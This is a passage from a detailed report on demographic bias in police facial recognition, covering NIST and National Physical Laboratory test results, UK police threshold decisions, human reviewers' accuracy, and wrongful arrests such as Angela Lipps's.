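Also in 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested recognition itself by using Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a collection of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and a disproportionate number of them were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, although the company recommended 99% for police work. It added that the mugshots may have over-represented people of colour, which would produce more false matches for them. Both points are fair, but Amazon was selling the product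 to police with a default setting that it considered unsuitable for police work.

NIST's 2019 study was far larger, covering 189 algorithms. False match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In many algorithms they were highest for African, East Asian and South Asian faces, according to Geradts's summary in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026).

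### NIST's current results

NIST has kept testing new software in the same way. To measure false positives, it compares over a billion pairs of good-quality photographs, each pair showing two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It uses country of birth as a rough substitute for race.

The best program as of March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one pair in 50 for West African women over 65. The unrounded rates differ by a factor of 358.

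That number exaggerates the usual gap, because it compares the best and worst results among many narrow groups, some with little data. Averages over the ten best programs are more reliable. West Africans had about 23 times as many false positives as Eastern Europeans, women had 4.6 times as many as men, and people over 65 had 2.9 times as many as people aged 20 to 35. Misses varied much less between groups.

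Some of the gap may arise because countries use different cameras and lighting, and some may make more clerical errors. If a visa photograph is filed under the wrong name, a correct match can look like a false one. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. A supplier's private estimate deserves less weight than NIST's tests, but nobody has measured the gap well on real police searches.

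The ratios also don't carry over from pairs of photographs to searches, because the number of similar people in the database matters too. In the figures used by the National Physical Laboratory, 82% of the white, Black and Asian people arrested in England and Wales were white and 10% were Black. If a database had the same mix, and the software confused people only with others of their own race, a search for a Black person would involve far fewer potential look-alikes than a search for a white person. A 23-fold gap per comparison would then become a gap of less than threefold per search. The gap per search would be larger in a city where police hold many more pictures of Black people.

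### The test of Britain's police database

The most detailed British evidence is in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025), which evaluates Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the software used to search the Police National Database.

The laboratory reused the photographs that Mansfield had collected in 2022 for a test of NEC's software. The 401 volunteers included 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. Their pictures were custody-style portraits, phone photographs, ordinary snapshots and selfies, all with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The reference database held about 180,000 custody pictures, 30,000 for each sex in each of the three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

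With no threshold, the right person was the top result in all but three of the 3,513 searches, too few errors to show a difference between groups. Large differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold. The table gives the true positive rate for everyone and then the false positive rates.

| Threshold | True positives, all | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
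|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, nearly all the false positives among Black people came from searches for women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, 5.3% compared with 3.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. A single rate for women or for Black people would therefore obscure large differences within each group.

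The false positive rate for Black people was about 137 times the white rate at a threshold of 0.80, ten times at 0.75 and just over four times at 0.70. The gap between the two rates grew from about 5 percentage points to 21 and then 39, so the falling ratio does not mean the software became fairer. The ratio of 137 is very uncertain because the white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error and probably reflects a single search that returned a false positive. The rate for Black women is much more certain, with a plausible range of about 5% to 15%.

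Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed some groups more often than others. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people, including 83.0% of Black men. A miss usually doesn't harm the person in the picture, and may benefit them, but it can disadvantage the victim of a crime.

The results by age seem to contradict NIST's. At 0.80, people aged 42 to 76 had a false positive rate of 0.1%, against 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. The likely reason is that half the faces in the laboratory's database were of people aged 22 to 40, so a 65-year-old had few people of a similar age to be confused with. NIST, by contrast, compares people with others in their own age group.

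The test produced no false positives at 0.90 in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be nearly 0.08%. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody pictures, over 100 times as many as the test, so by the N × f rule the rate there could be as high as 8%.

### Whose faces come up by mistake

In a retrospective search, a false match mainly endangers someone whose picture is in the database, because detectives may investigate that person. The laboratory therefore also counted whose faces ranked first when the person sought was not in the database. It did this first with an equal mix of probe images from the six groups, then with a mix adjusted to match arrests. These are the results at a threshold of 0.70.

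| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, equal mix | Share of wrong top candidates, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

The software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnic group, so if police search mainly for white men, more of the wrong candidates are white men. Changing the mix of probe images cut Black women's share of the wrong candidates from 37% to 9% and raised white men's from 4% to 29%. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

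That is true of these shares, but the algorithm's bias still matters. With the arrest mix, Black women accounted for 1% of the searches and 9% of the wrong top candidates, while white men accounted for 69% and 29%. Black men and women together made up a quarter of the wrong candidates but are 4% of the population of England and Wales.

The test database probably overstates Black women's share of errors, because it held as many pictures of them as of white men, while a real custody database holds far fewer of them. However, software updates cannot change whom police choose to investigate.

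With no threshold and an equal mix of probe images, the wrong top candidates were spread fairly evenly, at between 13% and 20% per group. A threshold made the distribution less even, but most searches for people not in the database then returned nobody, so every group had fewer false matches.

### Police raise the threshold, then lower it

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The government had upgraded the algorithm in 2021, and Home Office tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men.

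The Police National Database applies a threshold, unlike the retrospective searches that Mansfield tested. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, responded to the findings by ordering a higher threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its decision the following month.

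At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have reduced the number returning a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Detectives understandably objected, but some of the 10,500 lost results must have contained only incorrect matches.

The laboratory's test can't show how many correct matches police lost. At 0.90, the software still found 92% of the people it should have found, which suggests that police lost few, but the volunteers' photographs were much better than most frames from shop cameras, so real searches would have lost more. The police could have measured the loss by taking a few hundred searches whose results disappeared and checking how many had led to the right person. If they did, they should publish the result, because the argument for the reversal depends on it.

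Pete Fussey, who reviewed the early London trials, questioned whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The best reply is that some of the lost leads were probably correct and involved serious crimes. That might justify a lower threshold for a murder investigation, but not for every search.

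The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, a true positive rate above 99% corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps were large. This is hard to reconcile with the department's description of the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

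Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The government received the final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish it until December. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing, since the regulator had been meeting the Home Office and police regularly. In Preston, Lowe and colleagues' *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, four police and crime commissioners and deputy mayors, who oversee local forces, described the bias as built in and concerning.

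The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the government ordered an inspection and a new algorithm.

### The replacement and the inspection

The laboratory tested the new algorithm, from Idemia, on the same volunteers and almost the same database. This time the scores did not overlap. Correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, and the highest-scoring strangers scored between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold between those ranges, such as 3,500, gave no false positives and no misses for any group.

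Gaps reappeared when the National Physical Laboratory deliberately chose worse settings. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. At a threshold of 2,212, its false positive rate was 2.0% overall, 3.8% for Black women and 1.5% for white people. These differences were not statistically significant and were far smaller than Cognitec's at a similar overall rate.

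The Home Office has described the algorithm as usable with no significant demographic variation. This is fair for good pictures and a database of 180,000. In the test, raising the threshold by roughly 480 points cut false positives tenfold. If that pattern continued, a threshold of about 3,300 would keep the false positive rate near 1% in a database of 19 million, and it would still be below the lowest score for a correct match in the test. Poor camera footage is the bigger worry, because it could push the scores of many correct matches below any such threshold and lead police to lower it again.

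The replacement algorithm does not appear to be in general use yet. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational tests early in 2026 and have the algorithm working that year, but it now plans to offer the replacement to police forces from 2027. It will be part of a new national facial matching service, which can also handle photographs that officers take in the street.

Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, about 15% more than in 2024, and 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures come from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. The share with a possible match was 56% before the brief change of threshold. If forces counted matches the same way in both periods, the increase is another sign that the current threshold is not strict.

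The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches, and that forces had kept custody pictures they should have deleted. The government had asked the inspectors to look at whether the bias had affected anyone, but that is very hard to establish because some forces had not recorded all their use of the technology.

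### Why the differences arise

The most common explanation is that training data underrepresents some groups. A network trained on few people from a group may not learn which features tell them apart, so their templates end up close together and two different people get a high similarity score. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection, took its pictures from news stories, and 77.5% of them showed men.

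The 2011 result supports this explanation, since Western and East Asian developers probably trained their algorithms on different faces. But some experiments with balanced data have still produced gaps between races and between men and women, and occasionally a less balanced collection has given fairer results. Balancing a collection also takes more than equal numbers of faces. The BUPT-Balancedface collection had equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the picture.

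Another possible cause is camera exposure. Darker skin can need different lighting to show the shape of a face, and a camera set for a bright background may lose that detail. This could help explain why Cognitec's software missed more Black men at a threshold of 0.90. It does not explain the false positives well, because the same volunteers posed for the same cameras, and at a threshold of 0.80 the false positive rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men.

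Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, examined image quality more directly, using 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups in passport photographs, degraded security camera stills and simulated video. Geradts measured how strongly ancestry affected the scores for pairs of different people, then adjusted for image quality, sex, age, glasses, headwear and facial hair. The effect fell only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations, so these factors together explained about a sixth of it.

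Hairstyles and make-up might explain some of the gap between women and men. Long hair can cover part of a face, and make-up can hide features or make two women look alike. Beards can make men easier to tell apart, or harder to recognise after a shave. There is little evidence for these explanations, and Geradts did not adjust for make-up. Differences between women and men also can't explain why the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. Particular hairstyles might contribute to that gap, and the laboratory could test this by masking the hair in its existing pictures and repeating the searches.

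How alike two people look to a program depends heavily on how its developer trained it. The Cognitec and Idemia tests used the same volunteers' faces, but the gaps in error rates between groups were very different. This is good evidence against the argument that the main cause of the gaps is that members of certain groups look more alike.

Computer-generated faces can be misleadingly similar. In Geradts' study, 70% of the West African faces produced by one generator were near-duplicates that had to be removed, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Using a different generator roughly halved the measured bias. Tests on real photographs also gave white people the fewest false matches, so the direction of the bias was more reliable than its size.

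The results on those real photographs cast doubt on the study's finding that groups hardly differ on passport photographs. On good-quality pictures of celebrities, false match rates still differed by a factor of 6 to 19 between the best and worst groups. NIST's results with visa-style photographs also suggest that good pictures don't remove the gap.

Training is probably the largest cause, but nobody outside the companies can check, because they don't publish their training data.

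### Which remedies work

Better training can narrow the gaps in error rates between groups. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Some had greatly reduced the gaps within two or three years. Others had not reduced the ratio of error rates between groups, and in some cases it had grown, even as total errors fell.

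More accurate software is not always fairer. Of the eight programs Geradts tested, the newest was the most accurate on security camera stills but had the largest differences between groups on video. Police therefore need to test each new version. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) tells forces to test routinely for bias from the design, the training data and the make-up of watchlists.

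Raising the match threshold takes effect immediately and needs no new software. The police chiefs' experience shows the drawback, but a different threshold may have worked better than the one they abandoned. In the Cognitec test, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. It lowered the overall true positive rate only from 99.0% to 97.4%, and the rates for Black and white people were almost equal, at 96.8% and 96.9%. Overall, police would lose 16 correct matches in every 1,000 searches for people in the database, and avoid about 25 false matches in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in it. The best threshold for the real database would be different, but it would be worth looking for.

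Another idea is to set a separate threshold for each group so that their false positive rates are equal. In the Cognitec test, the false positive rate for Black people was 0.6% at a threshold of 0.85. A threshold between 0.75 and 0.80 would have produced the same rate for white people. The false negative rates would still have differed slightly, with the software missing about 3% of Black people and 1% of white people.

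The practical problems are worse. Somebody would have to judge an unknown person's race from what may be a blurred picture, and many people don't fit a single category. If they got it wrong, the system would use the wrong threshold. Police would also be deliberately treating people differently by race, which would be hard to defend in public even if it reduced the total harm.

Forensic laboratories have a more informative alternative to a fixed threshold, called a likelihood ratio:

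likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the pictures show the same person ÷ probability of this score if they show different people

A ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times more likely if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Turning scores into ratios is called calibration, and a laboratory needs many pairs of pictures for which it already knows the answer to do it.

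The ratio still isn't the probability that the suspect is guilty, or even that the match is right. If 10,000 people were equally likely to be the person in the picture before the comparison, a ratio of 1,000 gives a suspect only about a 9% chance of being that person.

Calibration on a mixed population can hide bias. If strangers from one group tend to score high against each other, a high score is weaker evidence of a match for that group, but the formula gives the same likelihood ratio for that score in every group. Using generated faces, Geradts found a more than fivefold difference between the most and least favoured groups. Relative to the average, a reported ratio of 1,000 should have been about 470 for Indonesian faces and 2,600 for Northern European ones. If there were 10,000 possible people, the chance that the match is right would be about 4% in the first case and 20% in the second.

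Calibrating each group separately would correct this in principle, but it has the same problem as separate thresholds, because an expert would have to establish the suspect's group and build it into the evidence. It also didn't improve the overall quality of the ratios in Geradts' tests.

A method called score normalisation avoids racial labels. The version Geradts tested compares the probe image with 600 other faces of mixed origin, takes the 100 highest scores, and calculates their mean and standard deviation:

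normalised score = (original score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

A high score against a suspect counts for less if the face also has a high mean similarity to strangers. On simulated video, this adjustment reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 33 to 12, and cut misses from 53% to 30%. On real faces degraded to look like security camera footage, the ratio fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3.

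The same method failed on real surveillance pictures of 130 people when Geradts combined it with a calibration based on generated faces. Between 4% and 7% of pairs showing different people received a ratio above 1, which would count as evidence against an innocent person. A simpler version that used all 600 faces gave misleading results in only 0.5% of pairs, but it narrowed the gaps between groups less. Both versions need testing on more real footage before courts rely on them, because most of the 130 people were Croatian and the set was too small to compare groups.

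## How well people check the software's matches

Police forces usually respond to concerns about false matches by saying that a person reviews every match before anybody acts on it. Comparing two pictures of strangers is much harder than recognising friends and relatives, which people do well even from bad photographs. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) report in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* that the average person gets 20% to 30% of comparisons between strangers wrong. How much protection a reviewer adds depends mostly on who they are and whether they already know the software's answer.

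### Lists, alerts and forensic comparisons

In a retrospective search, the reviewer compares the probe image with a list of candidates and picks one face or none. In the Michigan search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the list held 243 images and the examiner chose the ninth (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*).

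After a live alert, the operator has a few seconds to compare two pictures before the person walks away. An officer can then look at the person and ask for a name, which a detective with only a photograph can't do. But people also make mistakes when comparing a photograph with someone in front of them. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. In the early London trials, officers rejected 16 live alerts but stopped the wrong person 14 times, so review caught at most just over half of those false alerts.

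Forensic examiners compare two faces feature by feature, often over days or weeks, and may write a report for a court. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) distinguish these examiners from facial reviewers, who are trained in a faster and less rigorous comparison that can produce leads.

### Choosing from eight candidates

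*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known test of candidate lists. The researchers used an older release of Cognitec's software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs and return the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the person in the probe image. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the right face or say that it wasn't there.

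When checking lists of possible matches from facial recognition software, untrained people were right 47.6% of the time, and passport officers who did this kind of check about 60 times a day were right 48.1% of the time. Half the lists contained no match, so somebody who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%. The average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time, according to a summary of the research in Medical Xpress (2018).

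An earlier group of students who had no time limit did no better, so the limit doesn't explain these results. The age of the pictures probably explains some of them, because the adults' earlier photographs were almost ten years old on average. Police may have a more recent mugshot, but their probe images are usually much worse than passport photographs.

Specialist examiners from the same passport office got 69.1% right. They missed the right person as often as everyone else but were less likely to choose a wrong one, and choosing a wrong person is the more important error in police work. Only seven took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

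Police lists can be many times longer than eight faces. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that both experienced reviewers and novices raised more false alarms and made fewer correct identifications with lists of 100 faces than with shorter lists. Accurate answers tended to come quickly. Reviewers who searched without finding a match tended to start guessing.

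This is a good argument against routinely showing reviewers 200 faces. With good pictures, a list of ten would lose very little. When a bad picture justifies a longer list, the reviewer should know that a late choice is less reliable than a quick one.

### Training and natural talent

Some people are exceptionally good at recognising faces without training. Psychologists call them super-recognisers, and some police forces recruit them. Phillips and colleagues compared 13 super-recognisers with 57 forensic examiners, 30 facial reviewers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students on difficult pairs of photographs. Towler and colleagues later gave super-recognisers a 20-pair forensic proficiency test that 16 examiners and 19 laboratories had also taken.

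Both tests measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that someone gives a higher "same person" rating to a randomly chosen matching pair than to a randomly chosen pair showing different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The table also includes results from the eight-candidate test, which Towler and colleagues gave to seven super-recognisers.

| Group | Eight candidates, share right | Pairs, 2018 test | Pairs, 2023 test |
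|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Passport officers or facial reviewers | 48% | 0.87 | – |
| Super-recognisers | 76% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Forensic examiners | 69% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Forensic laboratories, working as teams | – | – | 0.97 |

The 2018 comparison slightly favours the specialists, who had three months to finish while the students had one session. The extra time can't fully explain the specialists' higher scores, because the fingerprint examiners also had three months and scored only 0.76. Job title is also a poor predictor of an individual's accuracy. Every specialist group included somebody who scored below the typical student, and accuracy among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% and was unrelated to years of service.

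Police would gain more from testing staff before assigning them to check matches than from relying on experience. Evidence that training improves face matching is weak, and many users get no training. Only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, according to a US government audit cited by Stewart and Kukucka (2025) in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

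Super-recognisers seem well suited to spotting possible matches in live alerts, but relying on them to confirm a match is risky. They did well after seeing a pair of faces for two seconds, when examiners were no better than students. Examiners needed up to 30 seconds for their skill to show. But in the forensic test, nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same. The examiners made no errors of that kind, partly because they answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time, while super-recognisers almost never gave that answer.

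"Inconclusive" is often the right answer for poor footage. In *Peepers & Pixels*, participants were right 50.7% of the time when faces had ten pixels between the eyes and 35.9% of the time at five pixels, which was at or below chance. Their average confidence was still 77% and 71%. Reviewers may therefore not realise how little protection they provide with such pictures.

### Better software leaves harder mistakes

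A better algorithm makes the reviewer's job harder, as a bigger database does, because the wrong faces it returns look more like the person in the probe image. Argueta and colleagues describe a study in which Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer software, reviewers were less likely to choose the right person when that person was on the list, and less likely to reject the whole list when the person was absent. The newer algorithm may still be better overall, since it is more likely to put the right person on the list.

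People can more easily correct the software's misses than its false matches. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* points out that a reviewer can see that a face mask or an injury may have lowered a score. A false match from good software, however, usually involves two people who look alike.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how this problem changes with the threshold. They used four commercial algorithms to compare good photographs of about 2,000 people, then picked out pairs of strangers whom the software would confuse at different thresholds. They showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, without telling them what the software had decided.

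Volunteers mistook two strangers for the same person in 8.5% of the pairs that would pass only a loose threshold, one that lets through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They made the same mistake in 21% of the pairs that would pass a strict threshold, one that lets through between one in 100,000 and one in a million. They also rejected a third of the true matches.

Police shouldn't loosen their thresholds in response to the warning from Edakoth and colleagues that stricter settings can increase the risk in police work. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold that one pair in 1,000 exceeds gives 1,000 false matches, of which these volunteers would accept roughly 90. A threshold that one pair in 100,000 exceeds gives ten false matches, of which they would accept two or three. The stricter setting is far safer, even though reviewers catch a smaller share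 of the remaining false matches. National police databases need even stricter thresholds, so reviewers there would probably catch a still smaller share.

Volunteers also accepted more false matches from some algorithms than from others. At the strict setting, the published sensitivity figures imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% of those from the worst. However, each algorithm's result rests on only three pairs of faces. Hundreds of volunteers judged those pairs, so the estimates for them are precise, but the pairs may not be typical. If the difference held across many more pairs, it would be a good reason to test reviewers before buying software.

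There is some evidence that people and software make different mistakes. Towler and colleagues found that, among pairs of pictures showing different people, neural networks tended to give slightly higher scores to the pairs that looked least alike to humans. That would let reviewers catch some errors easily. But the test included only seven such pairs, and the networks were open-source programs rather than police products.

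### The machine's verdict

In practice, reviewers know that the software has suggested a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of that knowledge by showing volunteers pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people", regardless of whether the faces matched. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs labelled "same person" and 17% of those labelled "different people". A control group that saw no labels wrongly accepted 19%.

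The labels changed how much resemblance people wanted before saying "same", but didn't make them worse at telling faces apart. The effect was the same whether volunteers were told the label came from a computer or a person, although more of them said they distrusted other people's judgement than the computer's.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge whether two faces matched, before and after seeing a system's answer. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by copying every answer.

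Participants overruled some of the system's correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. In 138 of the 774 trials in which the system was wrong, they abandoned their own correct answer, most often when it had been a guess. An earlier study, *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), made the system fail only on pairs that people usually found easy, and participants still often failed to correct it.

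Information about a candidate's past may be more dangerous than a confidence score. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 people two simulated searches, each with three candidates, none of whom was the culprit. In one search, they randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the culprit, but they were no more likely to identify that person as the culprit.

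In the other search, one candidate, picked at random, was described as having convictions for similar crimes. Among participants who chose somebody, 51% chose him, compared with 26% for a man described as in prison at the time of the robbery and 23% for one described as a military veteran. Some participants clearly weren't reading carefully, since the man in prison couldn't have committed the robbery. This search showed only Black men and the other only white men, so race could also explain why the two kinds of information had different effects. The result is still worrying because police photographs often come with a criminal record.

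Hiding criminal records from the reviewer is therefore an easy improvement. Hiding scores and shuffling the list probably helps too, though none of these experiments tested this on police reviewers with real lists. In the Howard experiment, people given no label accepted about a quarter fewer false matches than people told "same", and recognised only slightly fewer true ones. But even a shuffled list implies that the software has found somebody. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. Picking one of them would be a provable mistake, so police could measure error rates in real work.

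### When a second opinion helps

A second reviewer helps most if they don't know what the first one decided. If each independently accepts 21% of false matches, and police require both to agree, about 4% get through. In practice more would, because nearly everyone mistakes some pairs of strangers for the same person. Requiring agreement also rejects more true matches. If each reviewer recognises 67% of them, as the untrained volunteers did, both would recognise about 45%.

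A second reviewer who knows that a colleague said "match" is in the same position as the volunteers who saw a label, and is likely to repeat some of the first reviewer's errors. The same is true of an investigating officer who looks at a picture after an operator has endorsed it. A second approval may therefore add much less than an independent check would.

People checking a match can average their independent ratings instead of having to agree unanimously. Phillips and colleagues found that the typical score became perfect (1.0) when they averaged the ratings of four examiners or three super-recognisers. Averaging the ratings of ten students gave only 0.88, less than a typical examiner scored alone. Asking everyone in a police station whether two faces match is therefore a poor substitute for asking an expert.

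Combining a person with a machine can work even better. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score gave a typical result of 1.0, better than two examiners together. Adding the weakest algorithm gave no improvement. In the experiments where people with a machine's help did worse than the machine, participants decided for themselves how much weight to give its answer, whereas averaging uses a fixed rule and keeps the person's original judgement.

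The gain would probably be smaller in a police search. The software selects candidates for their high scores, so averaging in the same score again adds little. A score from a different algorithm would be more informative, although Towler and colleagues found that combining networks with similar designs and training data helped little.

Police could also send the chosen candidate to a forensic examiner who sees only the two pictures. Examiners averaged 8.7 hours on the proficiency test's 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes a pair. British police got at least one possible match in roughly 216,000 searches in the year to March 2026. Examining one candidate from each would take about 94,000 hours, the work of around 60 full-time examiners. At £40 an hour, that would cost under £4 million a year, or under £8 million with a second, independent examiner. Worse pictures might take longer, and Britain would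 have to find and train the staff. But police could start with the far fewer cases in which the match is the main reason to suspect somebody, and use quick reviews for the rest.

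## How false matches lead to wrongful arrests

When a reviewer accepts a false match, a detective receives the wrong name. The detective, a prosecutor and a judge usually each have a chance to catch the mistake before it leads to an arrest. In most of the known cases, one of them could have caught it by making a phone call or checking a bank statement.

### Angela Lipps and the Fargo bank fraud

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Cameras recorded her, but police didn't know who she was. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, which has its own facial recognition software, searched with the photograph on the fake card. The software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after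 alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

West Fargo's detectives didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they gave the lead to Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it. The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later explained that this mattered because the photograph on a fake card doesn't have to show the person using it.

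The software may have matched the face correctly. If the fraudsters had copied Lipps's picture from social media onto the card, the search found the right person, and she was one of their victims. If they had used somebody else's picture, it was an ordinary false match. The public accounts don't establish which happened, but in either case the match would not show that she was the woman in the video.

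Lipps's lawsuit says the woman in the video had a different build, facial features and tattoos. It also alleges that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, did not disclose that the result came from the fake card or that such results are only leads, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Zibolski noted in KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) that the local prosecutor's office reviewed the case and did not stop it.

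US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee, over 1,200 miles away, at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve with four cents and no winter coat. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

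Going by the dates, Lipps spent 163 days in jail, a little over five months rather than the six that news reports usually give. The match explains the last 55 days, but it only partly explains her time in Tennessee, where she was also waiting for a court to resolve alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. Zibolski said his department could have resolved the matter sooner if the county jail had told it that Lipps had arrived. That is probably true, but the bank records existed before anyone asked for a warrant.

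Zibolski at first defended the investigation. On 24 March 2026 he apologised to the community, though not to Lipps, because the case was still open. She sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2 December 2026).

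### The checks that police skipped

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop in 2018. A search of about 49 million images had returned an old driving licence photograph of him. Detectives showed the picture to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but had never seen the thief in person. They held Williams for about 30 hours and didn't ask where he had been on the day of the theft until he was in custody.

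In 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim's description of the carjacker hadn't mentioned a pregnancy. Asking the victim whether the carjacker was pregnant would probably have cleared her. Argueta and colleagues point out that police had also shown the victim an old licence photograph of Woodruff when a newer one existed.

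New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 for indecent exposure, although the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. They charged him without taking the difference in size seriously or checking his phone records, which placed him about 12 miles from the scene. He spent more than two days in jail.

After a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, facial recognition software gave what officers called a 93% match with Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Police checked a database of number-plate readings, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the area around the day of the crime. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the officer who then applied for the warrant left this out. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Dillon needed nearly a year to clear his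 record.

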